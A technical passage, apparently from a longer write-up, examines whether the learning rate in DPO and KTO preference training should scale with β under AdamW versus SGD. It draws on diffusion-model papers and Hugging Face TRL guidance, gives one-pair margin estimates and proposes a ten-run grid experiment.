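Inverse scaling sets η proportional to 1/β. The clearest example comes from image generation, where Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. They called the method Diffusion-DPO. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which extends it to compare images made from related prompts, uses the formula

η = (2000/β) × 2.048e-8

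It follows Wallace and colleagues in using AdamW for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Adafactor for the larger SDXL.

β is in the thousands here because the margin has different units. The probability of a whole image is hard to compute, so the loss compares how accurately the trained and reference models predict the noise in the preferred and rejected images. The differences between these squared errors are tiny. Leaving aside other constants in the loss, a pair at β = 5,000 is close to saturation when the margin reaches 0.0006.

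The argument for scaling the learning rate inversely with β is that β multiplies the gradient. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video generator, warns that β = 5,000 can make gradients explode when the margin is negative. It argues that Diffusion-DPO therefore needs gradient clipping and a learning rate as low as 1e-8, which slows training. When the developers lowered β and raised the learning rate, training converged much faster.

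The logistic weight cannot make the gradient explode on its own. It starts at 0.5 and never exceeds 1, so it can at most double for a wrongly ordered pair. The gradient is also multiplied by β, which is large but constant. SGD therefore needs a small learning rate, and scaling it by 1/β keeps the margin's early rate of change the same for every β. AdamW already cancels the factor of β, as does Adafactor, a related optimizer that saves memory by storing squared gradients in compressed form.

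With Adam-type optimizers, scaling η inversely with β makes the early training speed depend on β again. Cutting β tenfold and raising η tenfold makes the margin grow ten times faster at first. The Step-Video team gives no values for its new settings. If it used an Adam-type optimizer, the higher learning rate alone could explain the faster convergence.

*Diffusion-RPO* uses β = 5,000 in all its experiments, so it doesn't test the formula. At that value the formula gives a learning rate of 8.2e-9, which looks too low for AdamW. If each step moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate, 1,000 steps can move it by only about 0.000008.

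*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) follows the settings of earlier work but describes the learning rate as a base rate of 1e-8 multiplied by the batch size of 2,048. This gives 2.048e-5, which is 2,500 times the formula's value at the same β. The matching digits suggest that the formula's 2.048 also comes from the batch size and that someone dropped a factor of 1,000, though neither paper confirms this. Anyone copying a rate of 1e-8 should check whether the training program multiplies it by the batch size.

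### What recent image and video papers do

Recent papers on image and video models mostly set the learning rate without reference to β. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) scales its rate by the batch size. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) and *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) use fixed rates. *Linear-DPO* (2026), which modifies the loss, searches over its own version of β at one learning rate. *JavisDiT++* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to generate video with matching sound, sweeps β and the learning rate separately.

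The table lists their settings. A dash means that the paper's training details do not name the optimizer.

| Work | Optimizer | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* | – | 5,000 | 1e-8 × batch size of 2,048 |
| *Towards General Preference Alignment* | AdamW or Adafactor | 5,000 | 1e-8 × batch size of 2,048 |
| *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* | AdamW | 5,000 | 1e-6 |
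| *Seeing Through Preferences* | 8-bit Adam | 5,000 | 5e-5 |
| *Linear-DPO* | AdamW | 250 or 500, from a search of 100 to 2,000 | 5e-6 |
| Liu and colleagues | – | 1,000 and 3,000 | 1e-5 |

At β = 5,000 alone, the highest learning rate is 50 times the lowest. These papers also differ in batch size and in whether they use adapters, and either difference could matter more than β.

*Seeing Through Preferences* also shows why a rule for setting the learning rate from β cannot carry over from one loss to another. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it uses the same learning rate for DPO at β = 5,000 and for DSPO, a different preference loss, at β = 0.001. Scaling the learning rate inversely with β would make DSPO's rate five million times higher than DPO's.

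Liu and colleagues use separate values of β for sound and video. In their sweep, 1,000 worked best for sound and 3,000 for video, but they later give the two values the other way round. They compared settings by the share of pairs with a positive margin, because β changes the scale of the loss. The best learning rate by this measure, 1e-5, was the highest of the three they tested. The measure ignores the size of the margin, so it cannot show whether a high rate moved the model too far.

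### Lowering the rate as beta falls

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page, part of the TRL manual, gives the opposite advice, telling users to lower the learning rate as β decreases. It states that "Each choice of beta has a maximum learning rate it can tolerate" before performance degrades. At the default β of 0.1, the rate should typically not exceed 1e-6. The page strongly recommends staying between 5e-7 and 5e-6, even with small datasets, and training for more passes if necessary.

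The page gives no formula for reducing the maximum learning rate. If the maximum fell in proportion to β, it would be 5e-7 at β = 0.05 and 1e-7 at β = 0.01. The second value is below the recommended range, so for small β the advice to reduce the maximum conflicts with that range unless the maximum falls more slowly than β.

Hugging Face also gives no reason for the limit, and the shape of the loss does not explain it. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the loss. The curvature of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is at most β²/4, and KTO's curvature also scales with β². A smaller β therefore flattens either loss, which by itself would keep plain gradient descent stable at a higher learning rate.

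A more likely explanation is a limit on how far the model moves. The KTO trainer uses AdamW by default, so lowering β hardly changes how fast the model moves early in training. It does delay saturation, so the model moves further by the end of the run, and a lower learning rate can compensate.

We can use the one-pair model of DPO to estimate how much the learning rate should change to compensate for a smaller β. Our example is a run of 1,908 steps, which is one pass over UltraFeedback at a batch size of 32. It uses an Adam-type optimizer with a learning rate of 5e-7, and we assume that each step would raise the margin by 0.05 without saturation. At β = 0.1, the final margin is 28. The table gives the factor by which the learning rate must be multiplied to keep that final margin at a smaller β. The SGD column assumes a run of the same length that also has a final margin of 28 at β = 0.1.

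| New β | Adam-type optimizer | Plain SGD | In proportion to β | In proportion to 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.01 | 100 |

At β = 0.01, keeping the same margin requires a learning rate about three times higher under SGD and about three times lower under Adam. Advice to raise the learning rate can therefore be directionally correct for SGD, as can advice to lower it for Adam.

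Neither rule holds the margin exactly constant. Under SGD, the final margin still grows when the rate is scaled inversely with β. Under Adam, lowering the rate in proportion to β eventually lowers it too much, because once the pair barely saturates, further cuts in β require almost no change in the rate. The factor by which the rate must change also depends on run length. With a quarter as many steps, the original run would saturate less, and the factor for Adam at β = 0.01 would be 0.64.

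One application of KTO appears to contradict Hugging Face's advice. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses AdamW to train language models that generate text by diffusion. It sets β = 0.1 with a learning rate of 1e-6 on one dataset, and β = 0.2 with 5e-7 on UltraFeedback. The product ηβ is the same in both, as inverse scaling would require. But UltraFeedback is several times larger than the other dataset, and each run made one pass, so the longer run may have needed a lower rate regardless of β.

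### Leaving the rate alone or changing the loss

With an Adam-type optimizer, the simplest choice is to keep the learning rate unchanged. This preserves the early speed while β still controls saturation. In the run above, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 at a learning rate of 5e-7 would raise the final margin from 28 to 76. Someone who lowers β to loosen the pull towards the reference model would want this increase, and it is a problem only if the original run had already moved far enough from that model.

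The choice of rule depends on the optimizer. TRL uses AdamW by default but lets users replace it. The example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses SGD with a learning rate of 1e-6, which is also TRL's default for AdamW.

That learning rate has a much smaller effect under SGD than under AdamW. By the earlier estimate for Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a first AdamW step at this rate raises the margin by about 0.5. By the same gradient measurements, an SGD step would raise it by about 0.003 at β = 0.1 and 0.0003 at β = 0.01. The example illustrates how to write the code, but a model trained with its learning rate would probably learn very little.

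Adam also fails to cancel β's effect on the gradient's scale when the loss has another term. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a method for video generation, adds a supervised loss that keeps the model close to good examples. Liu and colleagues likewise add their generator's ordinary training loss to DPO. β multiplies only the DPO gradient, so cutting β tenfold makes the other term ten times stronger relative to DPO at the start of training. Adam cannot restore the balance because it receives only the sum of the two gradients. Changing the learning rate cannot restore it either, because that scales both terms together.

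In *Reg-DPO*, the supervised term became much more useful when its weight was roughly as large as the factor multiplying the DPO gradient. At a weight of 125, the model's total score was 44, compared with 30 for DPO alone. Since the DPO factor depends on β, a weight chosen at one β may be unsuitable at another. The paper also finds that a larger β makes the factor start higher but fall more steeply, so even with a well-chosen weight, the supervised term becomes stronger relative to the DPO gradient as the pairs saturate.

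Dividing the DPO term by β, as in Kruzhilov's normalized loss, would keep its initial balance with the other loss terms the same for every β. When DPO is the only term, switching to this loss has the same effect as leaving the learning rate unchanged under AdamW, or dividing it by β under SGD. Kruzhilov describes the switch as a small change to the loss that fits into existing DPO programs such as TRL.

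### Starting values and joint searches

Other manuals suggest starting values but do not link the two settings. Thinking Machines recommends starting with β = 0.1 and a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-5. An example in the documentation of Ludwig, an open-source training framework, uses β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7 to train adapters on Llama 3.1 8B. Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for adapters, which is twenty times Ludwig's rate. For someone who changes β, an unsuitable starting learning rate could be a bigger problem than the choice of rule for adjusting it.

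Searching over β and the learning rate jointly avoids relying on any one rule. Mahadik and colleagues varied both while fixing the batch size, the clipping threshold, Adam's constants and the schedule's shape, all of which can also affect how far the model moves. The rules are still useful for choosing which learning rates to include.

### A worked case: from 0.1 to 0.01

The next table applies each rule to the opening example, a move from β = 0.1 with a learning rate of 5e-7 to β = 0.01. The last column gives the margin that the one-pair model predicts for AdamW over the same 1,908 steps as before. The original run ends at a margin of 28.

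| Rule | Learning rate at β = 0.01 | Main assumption | Final margin with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it in proportion to 1/β | 5e-6 | SGD, with the early speed held constant | 285 |
| Leave it alone | 5e-7 | Adam cancels β, and more movement is acceptable | 76 |
| Use the normalized loss with AdamW | 5e-7 | As above | 76 |
| Keep the final margin constant | 1.6e-7 | The one-pair model is accurate | 28 |
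| Lower it in proportion to β | 5e-8 | Movement must fall sharply to avoid damage | 9 |
| Search both settings | Chosen by the results | The range includes the best settings | – |

Hugging Face's advice for KTO does not correspond to exactly one row of the table. Hugging Face recommends lowering the learning rate as β decreases, but 5e-7 is already the bottom of its recommended range. The row that keeps the learning rate proportional to β follows the strictest interpretation of this advice.

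Ten runs would be enough for a first comparison of these rules. The grid below combines the two values of β with five learning rates, each about three times the one before. The entries are again predicted margins for AdamW.

| Learning rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5e-8 | 8 | 9 |
| 1.6e-7 | 17 | 28 |
| 5e-7 | 28 | 76 |
| 1.6e-6 | 41 | 169 |
| 5e-6 | 52 | 285 |

All ten runs should use the same starting model, data order, number of steps and schedule. The team should record the margin without multiplying it by β, and measure the KL divergence at several checkpoints using answers sampled from the trained model. The "kl" value that TRL's KTO trainer logs is unsuitable because, according to Hugging Face, the trainer estimates it by pairing prompts with mismatched answers from the same batch.

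The early checkpoints show whether Adam cancels β. If it does, the margins of the two runs at each learning rate should grow at nearly the same rate at first. If the margin grows about ten times more slowly in the run with β = 0.01, the cancellation has failed and the case for inverse scaling is stronger. The loss curves can also be compared, because the run with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7 has the same ηβ as the run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5e-6. Their DPO losses should be nearly equal, even though the second run moves much further. A large difference would suggest that the gradients of the margins changed during training, which is most likely in the run with a predicted margin of 285.

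Benchmark scores then show which learning rate works best at β = 0.01. If 5e-6 is clearly best, that would favour scaling the learning rate inversely with β. If 5e-7 is best, that would favour keeping the rate unchanged, and if a lower rate is best, that would support Hugging Face's advice.

Comparing β = 0.1 at 5e-7 with β = 0.01 at 1.6e-7 is especially useful because the model predicts the same margin for both. If their measured KL divergences also match, a difference in scores would suggest that β matters beyond how far the policy moves, for example by changing which pairs the policy learns from. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between seeds. If the best learning rate for either β is at an end of the grid (5e-8 or 5e-6), the team should extend the grid before choosing a rule.
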